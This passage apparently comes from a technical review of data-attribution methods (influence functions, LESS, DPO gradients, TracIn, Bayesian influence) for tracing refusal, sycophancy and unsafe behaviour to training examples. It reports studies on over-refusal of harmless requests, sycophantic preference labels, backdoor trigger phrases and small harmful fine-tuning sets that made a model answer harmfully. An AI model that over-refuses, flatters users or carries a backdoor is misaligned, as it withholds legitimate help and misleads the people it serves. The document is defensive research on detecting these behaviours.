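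Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapted gradient similarity to instruction data in *LESS*, a method for picking the examples that best teach a chosen skill. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using a running record of past gradients, so LESS compares the query's gradient with the step Adam would take on the example. It uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two vectors, because plain dot products favour short responses, whose gradients tend to be larger when averaged over tokens. To save space, LESS uses LoRA gradients and compresses each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities.

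LESS gets Adam's record of past gradients from a warm-up run of four passes over a random 5% of the data, and adds up the scores from the checkpoint after each pass. It therefore uses four checkpoints rather than one, but they all come from the warm-up run, so they don't show how the model under investigation developed. In the original experiments, training on the best-scoring 5% of about 270,000 examples often worked better than training on all of them.

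The more recent *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. The researchers sorted a pool of instruction data into ten bands by similarity to a query set and trained Llama 2 7B separately on 500 examples from each band. When they measured similarity with LESS, the loss on the query set rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest. When they used hidden states or sentence embeddings, the loss showed no consistent pattern. But on four of the five tasks, the closest band by sentence embedding gave better test scores than the closest band by LESS, despite a much higher query loss. For someone tracing refusals, this suggests that gradients can find the examples that make a particular refusal more likely without finding those that make the model refuse more often.

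### The gradient of a preference pair

The formulas so far apply to any training loss. For a reward model, the usual choice comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives the chosen response a score r₁ and the rejected response a score r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen one is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

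Bradley-Terry loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to each score doesn't change the probability or the loss.

DPO keeps this loss but replaces each score with a quantity computed from the language model itself. Let π(y) be the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, and π₀(y) the probability under the frozen starting model. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, the difference in scores becomes:

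s = β [log π(c)/π₀(c) − log π(d)/π₀(d)]

The constant β, often around 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The DPO loss is −log σ(s). To find its gradient, note that the derivative of −log σ(s) with respect to s is −σ(−s). The frozen model doesn't depend on the weights in training, so its terms vanish and the chain rule gives:

∇(DPO loss) = −β σ(−s) [∇log π(c) − ∇log π(d)]

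The bracket contains the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability minus the direction that raises the rejected response's. The pair's weight is σ(−s). If β is 0.1, and the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 8 since the start while the rejected response's has fallen by 12, then s is 2 and the weight is 0.12.

Putting this gradient into the influence function cancels the two minus signs:

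influence of a pair on f = β σ(−s) [(∇f)ᵀH⁻¹∇log π(c) − (∇f)ᵀH⁻¹∇log π(d)]

H is now the Hessian of the preference loss. Apart from the weight, the score is the effect of imitating the chosen response minus the effect of imitating the rejected one.

Suppose the query is a refusal to forge a doctor's note. In one pair, the chosen response is a polite refusal and the rejected one is a curt refusal. Their terms in the bracket are 3.0 and 2.8, so the pair contributes only 0.2, even though its chosen response shows the same behaviour as the query. In another pair, the chosen response explains how to kill a Python process and the rejected one refuses to. Their terms are 0.1 and 2.5, so the pair contributes −2.4. This second pair teaches the model to refuse less, even though nothing in it is harmful.

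Because a pair's weight shrinks during training, a pair that strongly influenced the model early on may score near zero at the final checkpoint. Cosine similarity between raw gradients removes the weight completely, since multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its direction. Well-learned pairs can then score highly again, but they are treated as if they still affected training as much as the other pairs.

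### Why PPO leads back to the reward model

When developers use a separate reward model, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), the preference pairs affect the language model only through the reward model's scores for its responses. The language model's loss has no term for an individual pair, and therefore no gradient for one. An influence function can score the pairs using the reward model's loss, which does include them.

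Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used this approach in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, an early attempt to trace the side effects of preference training to its data. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with either PPO or DPO. On average, performance on a test of recognising immoral actions improved by 31%, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25%, leakage of private information rose by 12%, and toxicity hardly changed.

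SFT caused most of the increase in bias. The test asked the models whether they agreed with biased statements, so the researchers suspected that helpfulness data had made the models more inclined to agree with users, a form of sycophancy. They did not test this. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO. A plausible reason is that 5.7% of the chosen responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, so imitating the chosen responses alone teaches some toxicity, while the contrast within pairs mostly discourages it.

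To attribute these changes, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju paired each model's answers from before and after a training stage. For PPO, they used DataInf to estimate how each training pair had affected the reward model's preference between the two answers. For DPO, they used the language model's own loss instead. The average scores agreed with the observed trends, and the pairs they picked out as harmful mostly received the scores they expected. This is weak support for the scores, because they didn't test them by removing pairs and retraining.

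The PPO scores also measure only a pair's effect on the reward model, leaving out how the reward model then affects the language model. A pair may teach the reward model to favour flattery, but it will have little effect if the language model rarely flatters anyone during PPO. A small preference for confident answers could have a large effect if the language model can easily make every answer sound more confident. The study used a public reward model based on GPT-J, which is a different model from the four that the researchers trained, and its gradients don't show how those four would respond to its scores.

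### Finding biased labels in reward-model data

Attribution is better justified when the reward model itself is the object of study. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores could find biased labels they had planted. They made two versions of a dataset of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. In one, they swapped the labels of 6.56% of pairs to favour the longer response. In the other, they swapped 4.17% to favour the response that language models rated as more sycophantic. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each version.

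The queries were small sets of comparisons without the bias. The length set contained 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and short, and the sycophancy set contained 171 pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and objective. Min's team used a version of DataInf to estimate how much each training pair raised the loss on the query set, and flagged the pairs with the highest scores.

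The usual measure for such a detector is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen biased pair ranks above a randomly chosen unbiased one. Influence scores had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on outliers or uncertainty and 0.5 for guessing. At the same rate of false alarms, they found 14.8% more of the sycophantic labels than GPT-4o, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

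An AUC of 0.711 would still mean many false positives in practice. About 625 of the 15,000 pairs had labels swapped for sycophancy. A detector of roughly this quality might catch half of them while wrongly flagging a fifth of the rest. It would then flag about 3,200 pairs, of which only about 310 had swapped labels. The list is useful for directing human reviewers, but deleting everything on it would mostly remove good data.

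The results also depended heavily on the query set. Fifty comparisons were enough for accurate detection, which makes expert labelling affordable. But the AUC fell to 0.620 when the query pairs came from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. The bias is evidently harder to detect when the query set differs from the training data in topic or style.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so Min and colleagues also applied the length query to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, 38 to be correctly labelled and 15 to be ties. Of 100 random pairs, they judged 13 to be mislabelled. The difference is large, but it concerns errors related to length and doesn't show that the method works as well for sycophancy.

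Computing gradients took most of the time. The team compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while approximately preserving dot products. Processing 100,000 pairs this way took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. A researcher who has stored the compressed gradients can therefore run many queries quickly, as long as they all concern the same checkpoint.

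Deleting low-quality pairs is a harder test, because the retrained model has to improve. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried this in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They used TL;DR, a collection of human preferences between summaries, and discarded the original posts and most of the longer summaries to save computation. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA on the remaining pairs, about 8,500 in total. They then scored each pair by its average influence on 100 validation pairs, using conjugate gradients, an iterative method, for the inverse Hessian.

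Removing the worst-scoring 10% of preference pairs raised accuracy by 1.5% compared with training on all of them, but the difference was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. The approximation may have added noise, because conjugate gradients assumes a fixed curvature matrix, and the matrix was re-estimated from a new batch of 20 examples at each iteration. The model also had to judge summaries without seeing the original texts, which limited how much it could learn from good labels.

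The same study found a sharper contrast when it removed the pairs rated most helpful. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence functions left it at about 56%. The two methods largely agreed on the worst pairs, but their agreement on the best was close to random. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters mainly for recognising harmful examples, but this remains a conjecture because the study used one small dataset and pruning gave only a modest gain.

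### How long responses hide unsafe tokens

All of these scores summarise a response as a single vector, which is a problem when only a few of its tokens matter. A harmful answer about insider trading contains many tokens that could appear in any business plan. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ordinary tokens outweigh the unsafe ones, so that the method retrieves harmless examples with a similar style.

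A simplified calculation shows how ordinary tokens can distort the ranking. Suppose each token contributes a vector of length 1, with all ordinary tokens pointing in one direction and all unsafe tokens pointing at right angles to it. The query is a harmful response with 190 ordinary tokens and 10 unsafe ones. A harmless training example, made up only of ordinary tokens, has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the query. A short harmful example, half of whose tokens are unsafe, has a similarity of only 0.74, so the method ranks the harmless example first. If the ordinary tokens are removed from all three texts, the short harmful example has a similarity of 1 and the harmless one has no tokens left to compare.

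The later version of this work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026), builds on the same idea. Its method, Denoised Representation Attribution, represents texts with either gradients or hidden states. It distinguishes critical tokens, which make a text unsafe, from neutral ones, such as stop words and harmless facts, and reduces the noise from the neutral tokens in both the target texts and the training examples. The method significantly improved the detection of jailbreak examples and gender bias, and it outperformed the best existing detectors, most of which rely on moderation classifiers. These classifiers can find only the categories of harm they were trained to recognise, whereas an attribution method can look for a new category using a few examples of it.

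Neutral wording shared by the two responses in a preference pair largely cancels, as it does in a contrastive query, so it distorts the pair's score less. This effect is weak when a short refusal is paired with a long compliant answer, especially because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens without correcting for length.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached an optimum, that the Hessian is invertible and that the change to the data is small. Fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes over the data, before the gradient is close to zero. Damping makes the Hessian invertible but also changes the influence estimate. Removing one pair out of 271,409 is a small change, but auditors are more likely to want to know the effect of removing a few thousand.

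Some papers play down the second assumption. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju say that their preference losses are convex (they curve upwards everywhere) and treat this as a theoretical basis for using DataInf. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between the two rewards. But the influence function moves the weights of the neural network that produces those rewards, and the loss isn't convex in those weights.

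One defence, from work by Juhan Bae and colleagues in 2022, is that a damped influence function approximates the effect of continuing training from the current weights with one example reweighted and with penalties for moving far from the current weights and predictions. Scores can be accurate in that sense and still disagree with full retraining. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) adds that scores based on gradients and the Hessian can become fragile in deep networks. Its method instead fine-tunes the model and measures how the outputs change.

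*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents the most direct challenge. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B chat models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. Twenty harmful examples among 230 harmless ones raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to about 90%. The researchers then checked whether each method could trace a harmful answer to the harmful examples. The comparison method matched the model's internal activations and used no gradients. The table gives the results for Llama, in per cent.

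| Method | Top example is harmful, half of data harmful | Top example is harmful, 8% of data harmful | Harmful examples found, 8% of data harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95.0 | 0.1 | 13.4 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 0.3 | 14.3 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| Activation similarity | 97.5 | 97.7 | 51.3 |

The last column gives the share of all harmful examples that rank in the top N, where N is the total number of harmful examples. Guessing would score about 8% in each of the last two columns. Two gradient methods did far worse than guessing at choosing the top example, so something must have consistently pushed harmless examples up the ranking. Activation similarity nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but it missed about half of the harmful examples in Llama and found only 16.1% in Mistral.

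The gradient methods worked in some settings. In a dataset of arithmetic problems, they traced at least 94% of answers to the right type of problem. They also found backdoor examples, which contain a trigger phrase that unlocks harmful answers, in more than 70% of cases when there was only one trigger phrase. With five, their accuracy fell to between 16% and 43%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that in a large model the damped inverse is almost the same in every direction, so methods that use the Hessian reduce to gradient similarity. Their argument relies on the Hessian having a low rank, meaning that the loss is curved in only a few directions. But those directions can still matter a great deal. If the curvature is 10 and the damping is 0.1, the damped inverse is 0.099 in the curved direction and 10 in a flat one. The two are close only if the damping is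 large compared with the curvature. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also found that the two methods' agreement on the most helpful pairs was close to chance, which suggests that curvature can make a difference even in a LoRA model.

The second explanation is convergence. The accuracy of gradient methods fluctuated between checkpoints during fine-tuning, while the accuracy of activation similarity stayed high. That fluctuation is a serious problem for anyone who has only the final checkpoint and cannot tell whether it is good for attribution.

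Third, and more fundamentally, the researchers argue that changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved its weights the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This result is weaker evidence against influence scores than it seems, because the scores depend on the direction of the movement as well as its length. Multiplying by the query's gradient is meant to distinguish a movement that changes the behaviour from an equally long one that doesn't.

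The test counts a method as successful if it retrieves harmful examples, but an influence function estimates the effect of reweighting one example. That effect may be small when nineteen other examples teach much the same thing. This difference cannot explain why the methods did worse than guessing, but it means that the test does not directly measure how well they estimate influence.

Later evidence is mixed. Jiao and colleagues found LESS strong and consistent across most of their experiments. In one setting, removing the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe improved the retrained model more than removing those chosen by WildGuard, a moderation classifier. LESS scales its gradients to the same length, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues tested plain gradient similarity without this scaling, which may explain part of the difference. Min found that DataInf can identify biased labels when the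 query set suits the training data. The group behind the original criticism has since moved away from weight gradients, which it considers too noisy and says take too much computation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) traces harmful content and backdoors using gradients with respect to the model's internal activations instead.

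## Why an example's effect changes during training

Gradient scores may fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next because the effect they estimate changes too. A model with a single weight is enough to show how.

Let w be the strength of a model's refusal, starting at 0. Training example A is a harmful request paired with a refusal. Its loss is ½(w − 1)², so training on it pulls w towards 1. The query Q is a borderline request, such as asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, that needs a careful answer rather than a flat refusal. The loss on Q is ½(w − 0.5)². The model trains on A alone with a learning rate of 0.5, which halves the distance between w and 1 at every step.

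| Steps taken | w | Loss on Q | Change in Q's loss at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.031 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.031 | +0.039 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.070 | +0.025 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |

The first step on A brings the model to the best weight for Q, and every later step makes the response to Q worse. At w = 1, A's gradient is zero, so any score that multiplies by this gradient is also zero for every query. If the query is refusal strength itself, a score of zero is badly wrong, because without A the weight would still be 0.

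For Q's loss, a score of zero happens to match leave-one-out retraining, because the loss is 0.125 both with A fully learned and without it. A's early benefit and later harm have cancelled. If training stops after three steps, the two methods give opposite signs. Q's loss is then 0.070 with A and 0.125 without it, so A has helped overall, but the gradients at that checkpoint indicate that A does harm. Both results are correct, because retraining measures A's effect over the whole run and the gradients measure only its effect on the next step.

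A's gradient vanishes here because the model can fit A perfectly. Suppose the training data also contained a harmless request with a loss of ½w². The weight would settle at 0.5, where A has a gradient of −0.5 and the harmless request has a gradient of +0.5, and an influence function would detect both. Scores are therefore most likely to vanish for examples that the model has learned almost completely, such as a stock refusal that recurs in thousands of conversations. A long response with unpredictable wording still has some loss, and therefore some gradient, at the end of training.

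### Preference pairs that fade from the score

DPO adds a second cause. It weights each pair's gradient by σ(−s), where s = βm, and this weight shrinks continuously as the model learns the pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also derives this result. The margin m is how far the chosen response's log-probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since DPO began. The table uses β = 0.1 and also gives the weight of a pair whose label contradicts what the model has learned, so that its margin is −m.

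| Margin m | Weight of a pair that agrees | Weight of a pair that contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

A margin of 40 can come from small changes per token, because the margin is a total over all the tokens. With two responses of 200 tokens each, it reaches 40 if the average log-probability per token rises by 0.1 in one and falls by 0.1 in the other.

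Suppose that 55 pairs teach a model to refuse some kind of request and one mislabelled pair, otherwise identical, teaches it to comply. Training settles where the opposing gradients balance, at a margin of about 40. Each of the 55 pairs then has a weight of 0.018 and the mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.982, so it scores about 55 times as high as any of the others. This ranking is useful for correcting labels, because deleting the mislabelled pair would let the margin keep growing, while deleting one of the others would lower it by only about 0.2. But someone trying to find out where the refusals came from would find the 55 pairs responsible at the bottom of the ranking.

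Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recorded this weight while training a translation model with 7 billion parameters. When they trained on pairs of translations that clearly differed in quality, margins grew and learning slowed after about 500 batches. When they added pairs of nearly equal quality, the margins on those pairs hardly moved and their weights stayed high.

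They also measured margins, multiplied by β, on pairs held out from training. After training with a β of 0.1 on clear pairs only, the average for clear pairs was 8.2, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.0003. But the standard deviation was 12, so many pairs had negative margins and weights close to 1. With the near-ties included in training, the average fell to 2.4, for a weight of about 0.08. Ambiguous pairs can therefore score higher than clear ones late in training simply because the model never learned the ambiguous ones. Tülu 3's preference data, whose rejected responses were picked at random, probably contain many ambiguous pairs.

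The weight is only one factor in a pair's gradient. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, finds that a shrinking weight often doesn't suppress the gradient from a rejected response to which the model already assigns a very low probability. That part of the gradient can stay large and noisy, so a pair the model has learned well may still influence it late in training, though not usefully.

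Prolonged DPO training can lower the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. The loss permits this because it depends on the margin between them. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 30, the margin still grows by 20. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the decline to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already improbable response moves probability towards the model's most likely output, which may be neither response in the pair. A pair whose chosen response is a refusal could therefore make that refusal more likely early in training and less likely later. For SFT, the same work considers analysing one step at a time to be often sufficient, but for DPO it recommends tracking how influence accumulates within and across passes over the data.

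### Bayesian influence functions

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) give a more general account in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, presented at ICLR 2026. They argue that networks learn in distinct phases, which can occur within a single training stage, and that an example's influence depends on the network's current phase.

Tracking an example's influence through a training run requires a measure that works at any checkpoint. The ordinary influence function does not, because it assumes that the model is at an optimum and that the Hessian is invertible.

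The Bayesian influence function replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over possible weights θ, called the posterior. If example i has loss ℓᵢ and importance aᵢ, the posterior is:

p(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−Σ aᵢ ℓᵢ(θ))

Weights that fit the training data well are therefore more probable. Raising aᵢ slightly makes weights with an above-average loss on example i less probable and the others more so. Per unit of importance, log p(θ) changes by the average of ℓᵢ minus ℓᵢ(θ). Multiplying this change by the measure f and averaging over the posterior gives:

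Bayesian influence of i on f = −Cov(ℓᵢ, f)

Let f be the loss on a query. Suppose that in three samples of the weights, the loss on a training example is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the loss on the query is 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The losses rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.02, so the influence is −0.02. Giving the example more importance would lower the query's loss, so a negative influence is helpful under this sign convention.

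To estimate the covariance, Lee's team start from a checkpoint and take many small steps, each combining a loss gradient, random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. They record every example's loss along the way and calculate how the losses vary together. The pull acts like damping, and the researcher has to choose its strength. The method can also score an example that the model has not yet trained on. That example's current importance is zero, so its score estimates the effect of introducing it.

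*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) introduced this version for individual checkpoints and reports that it is about as accurate as the best classical methods. It doesn't require fitting an inverse Hessian first, but each query takes more compute, so it suits a study of many checkpoints and few examples. EK-FAC would probably take less compute to score a few hundred thousand preference pairs at one checkpoint.

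### Why influence should flip and peak

The theory behind the phases is singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. In this theory, solutions that fit the data well compete with solutions that are simple. The theory favours solutions with a low score, which is approximately nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss, and λ measures its complexity.

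Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a complexity of 10, and a more elaborate one has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 20. The posterior concentrates on the simple solution until n reaches about 9,100, then shifts fairly abruptly to the elaborate one. Lee and colleagues treat this shift as an idealised picture of a network acquiring a new ability.

During such a transition the posterior covers two groups of weights, U before and V after, with probabilities u and v. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts:

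Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = [u·Cov_U + v·Cov_V] + u·v·(dᵢ × dⱼ)

The bracket is the average covariance within the two phases. In the last term, dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences in average loss on examples i and j between the two phases. This between-phase term is zero when the posterior is entirely in one phase and largest when the posterior is evenly split between the two.

Suppose U is a model that refuses anything resembling a harmful request, and V is one that distinguishes borderline requests from harmful ones. Suppose also that the covariance between a refusal example and a borderline query is 0.02 in U and −0.02 in V, and that their average losses fall by 0.2 and 0.6 respectively in the transition.

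| Probability of phase V | Within-phase part | Between-phase part | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |

The refusal example helps at first, helps most during the transition and then does harm. This illustrates the theory's two main predictions, that influence can change sign between phases and that it can peak during a transition. The peak should be highest for the examples on which the two phases differ most, so the examples whose influence rises sharply may be the ones most closely connected with a new ability.

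### Animals, plants and short removals

Lee and colleagues first tested the predictions on a tiny network with two linear layers. It learns which features belong to each of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns the broadest distinction first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. During training, the strength of each distinction in the network follows an S-shaped curve, and a distinction that is twice as strong in the data takes roughly half as long to learn.

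While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, the dog example improves its predictions for the sparrow, which shares the features of animals, and worsens them for the pine. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, the dog example worsens its predictions for the sparrow too. It still improves predictions for the cat until the network has to tell dogs from cats. Harmful influence peaks when the network's internal representations of the animals branch.

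Leave-one-out retraining produced similar curves, as did a mathematical derivation for this kind of network. The reported agreement with retraining is somewhat overstated, because the team presented the Bayesian settings that correlated best with it. Classical influence functions with damping, computed at successive checkpoints, also showed the pattern. The sign flips therefore do not depend on the Bayesian method, at least in this network, and someone with ordinary gradient tools could look for them.

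Leaving an example out of the whole run does not show when it mattered, so the researchers removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes over the data) at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt learning of the cat most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. Both times matched the extremes of the influence curve. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, as the order of the distinctions would suggest.

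This is good evidence that the scores identify when an example affects the network. But the team added up the difference in loss only during each 100-epoch window, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect lasted until the end of training, which a developer repairing a finished model would need to know.

### From toy data to language models

The language-model experiments used Pythia-14M, a 14-million-weight model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Lee and colleagues grouped tokens by their structural role in a text and measured the average influence between groups. They used correlations instead of raw covariances because the correlations were more stable.

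Very early in training, learning from one delimiter, such as an opening or closing bracket, helped the model predict others, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them. If a text contains "Harry Potter", a model can predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry", an ability called induction. Influence between tokens in such repeated patterns began to grow after only 128 steps, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. Other researchers had found that the model's circuit for induction develops on a similar schedule.

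The public checkpoints are sparse during part of this period, so the team trained another 14-million-weight model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first, so repetition was the only useful pattern. Shortly after the parts of the network responsible for induction began to form, influence between the repeated parts of the sequences rose suddenly, while influence involving the unrepeated parts did not.

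They then trained a model with 3 million weights repeatedly, multiplying the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps, starting at a different point in each run. All the runs had the same initial weights and data order.

- In windows starting at step 0 or 1,000, the extra emphasis delayed induction or prevented it from developing properly.
- A window starting at step 2,000 made little difference to the timing.
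- Windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made induction develop much sooner than in the untouched run, where it peaked at around step 9,000.

Influence measured in the unmodified run had indicated which windows would help. This is the paper's strongest result because it connects the scores to a deliberate change in training, and because the same data had opposite effects at different times. The experiment used only one set of starting weights, so the exact boundaries between the windows may not carry over to other runs.

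These results come from settings very different from the safety training of a chat model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between idealised Bayesian learning and real optimisers is the main theoretical gap in their work. In the theory, the posterior moves between solutions as the number of examples grows, while a real run follows one path that depends on the learning rate and the order of the data. The language models are also hundreds of times smaller than the 7B models in the OLMo 3 family, and the behaviours studied involve brackets, word endings and repetition. All the models started from random weights, whereas SFT starts from a model that already has most of its abilities. Safety fine-tuning may involve fewer abrupt transitions, or quite different ones.

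Evidence from larger models suggests that different data are useful at different stages of ordinary pretraining. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia runs with up to 12 billion weights. They scored each sampled example by how much its update reduced the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. Literature was more closely aligned with the path to the final model early in training, and science and technology became more closely aligned later. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, only 0–1% of examples pushed away from the final weights for most of the first 70,000 steps, but 8–10% did so near the end of the 143,000-step run.

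Some of that rise is expected because a model close to its final weights can easily overshoot them. The measure also doesn't capture an example's effect on particular behaviours. In the refusal example at the start of this section, every training step on A moves w closer to its final value, so the measure would always count A as helpful, even when A makes the response to Q worse.

### Direct evidence on refusal and sycophancy

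No published experiment appears to track how the influence of individual training examples on refusal or sycophancy changes during training. Several closely related studies measure either the behaviour over time or the influence of examples at one moment.

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at successive checkpoints, but they scored the training data mainly against a direction in the final model's activations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) follows 40 reinforcement learning runs for 1,000 steps, each with a reward that emphasises or suppresses one value. Sycophancy levels diverged between the emphasised and suppressed runs, which shows when the behaviour changed but not which examples changed it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds an internal direction that controls refusal in OLMo models by the end of SFT and has a larger effect at later checkpoints.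 As the paper notes, the checkpoints differ in data, objective and history, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any training stage. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* scores individual SFT examples for their effect on refusal, but it uses only one simulated gradient step at a single checkpoint.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement for refusal in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a study of over-refusal. They fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that looked harmful. In the early and middle parts of training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

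To explain this, the team tracked a gradient-based similarity between prompts, which indicates how strongly a training step on one prompt affects the model's first token in response to another. Similarity between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training. This cannot establish that a refusal example's influence on borderline requests is also stable, because the similarity measures only the size of an effect, not its direction, and leaves out how much the model still has to learn from the example. In the one-weight model, A's effect on Q reverses even though their similarity never changes, since both depend on the same number throughout.

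Experiments that change when whole groups of data appear, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did with their safety text, give better evidence that timing matters for safety. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing more systematically in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained only on safe text until safety data was introduced, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. This data included harmful web pages rewritten with warnings, conversations with refusals and, in some runs, tags that marked harmful text. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout.

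With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% generally produced the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. The researchers also generated text with SafeBeam, a search procedure that discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning gave the safest responses to ordinary harmful requests, but the later starts resisted optimised jailbreak suffixes better.

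An earlier start also means more safety data in total, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of timing. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. The start time also determines how long a model trains on safe text alone, and Sam's team did not score individual documents. Their results give developers a reason to test when to introduce safety data, but they do not show which refusals or rewritten pages had a different effect at 20% than they would have had at the start.

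## Scoring examples along the whole training run

A score from the final checkpoint can miss an example that shaped the model early, when the example's gradient was still large. Trajectory scores use the weights the model had when it trained on the example. The simplest add up an example's immediate effects. Others also estimate how much of each effect remains at the end of training, which requires better records of the run and usually more computation.

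### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which scores a training example by adding up how much a query's loss falls at each step that trains on it. If a model trains on one example at a time, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss. In the one-weight model of the previous section, training on the refusal example A lowers the loss on the borderline query by 0.125 at the first step, then raises it by 0.031 and 0.039 at the next two. A's score after three steps is 0.125 − 0.031 − 0.039 = 0.055, which equals the total fall in the loss.

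Real training uses batches, and nobody wants to measure every query's loss before and after every step. TracIn therefore approximates each change with gradients:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ (ηₜ/b) ∇ℓ(z, wₜ) · ∇ℓ(q, wₜ)

The sum runs over the steps t at which the batch of b examples included z. The learning rate is ηₜ, and wₜ is the set of weights just before the step. A positive score means training on z lowered the loss on the query q. The approximation is good only for small steps. With the very large learning rate of the one-weight model, it gives A a score of 0.219 instead of 0.055. In a small digit classifier trained at a normal rate, the approximate and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

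Computing this sum exactly would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a handful of saved checkpoints and assumes that the model trained on every example once between each checkpoint and the next:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z, wᵢ) · ∇ℓ(q, wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a saved checkpoint. The method doesn't need the order of the data, and it requires computing gradients over the dataset once per checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. In the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did. Garima and colleagues advise taking more checkpoints where the loss is falling quickly and few once it levels off.

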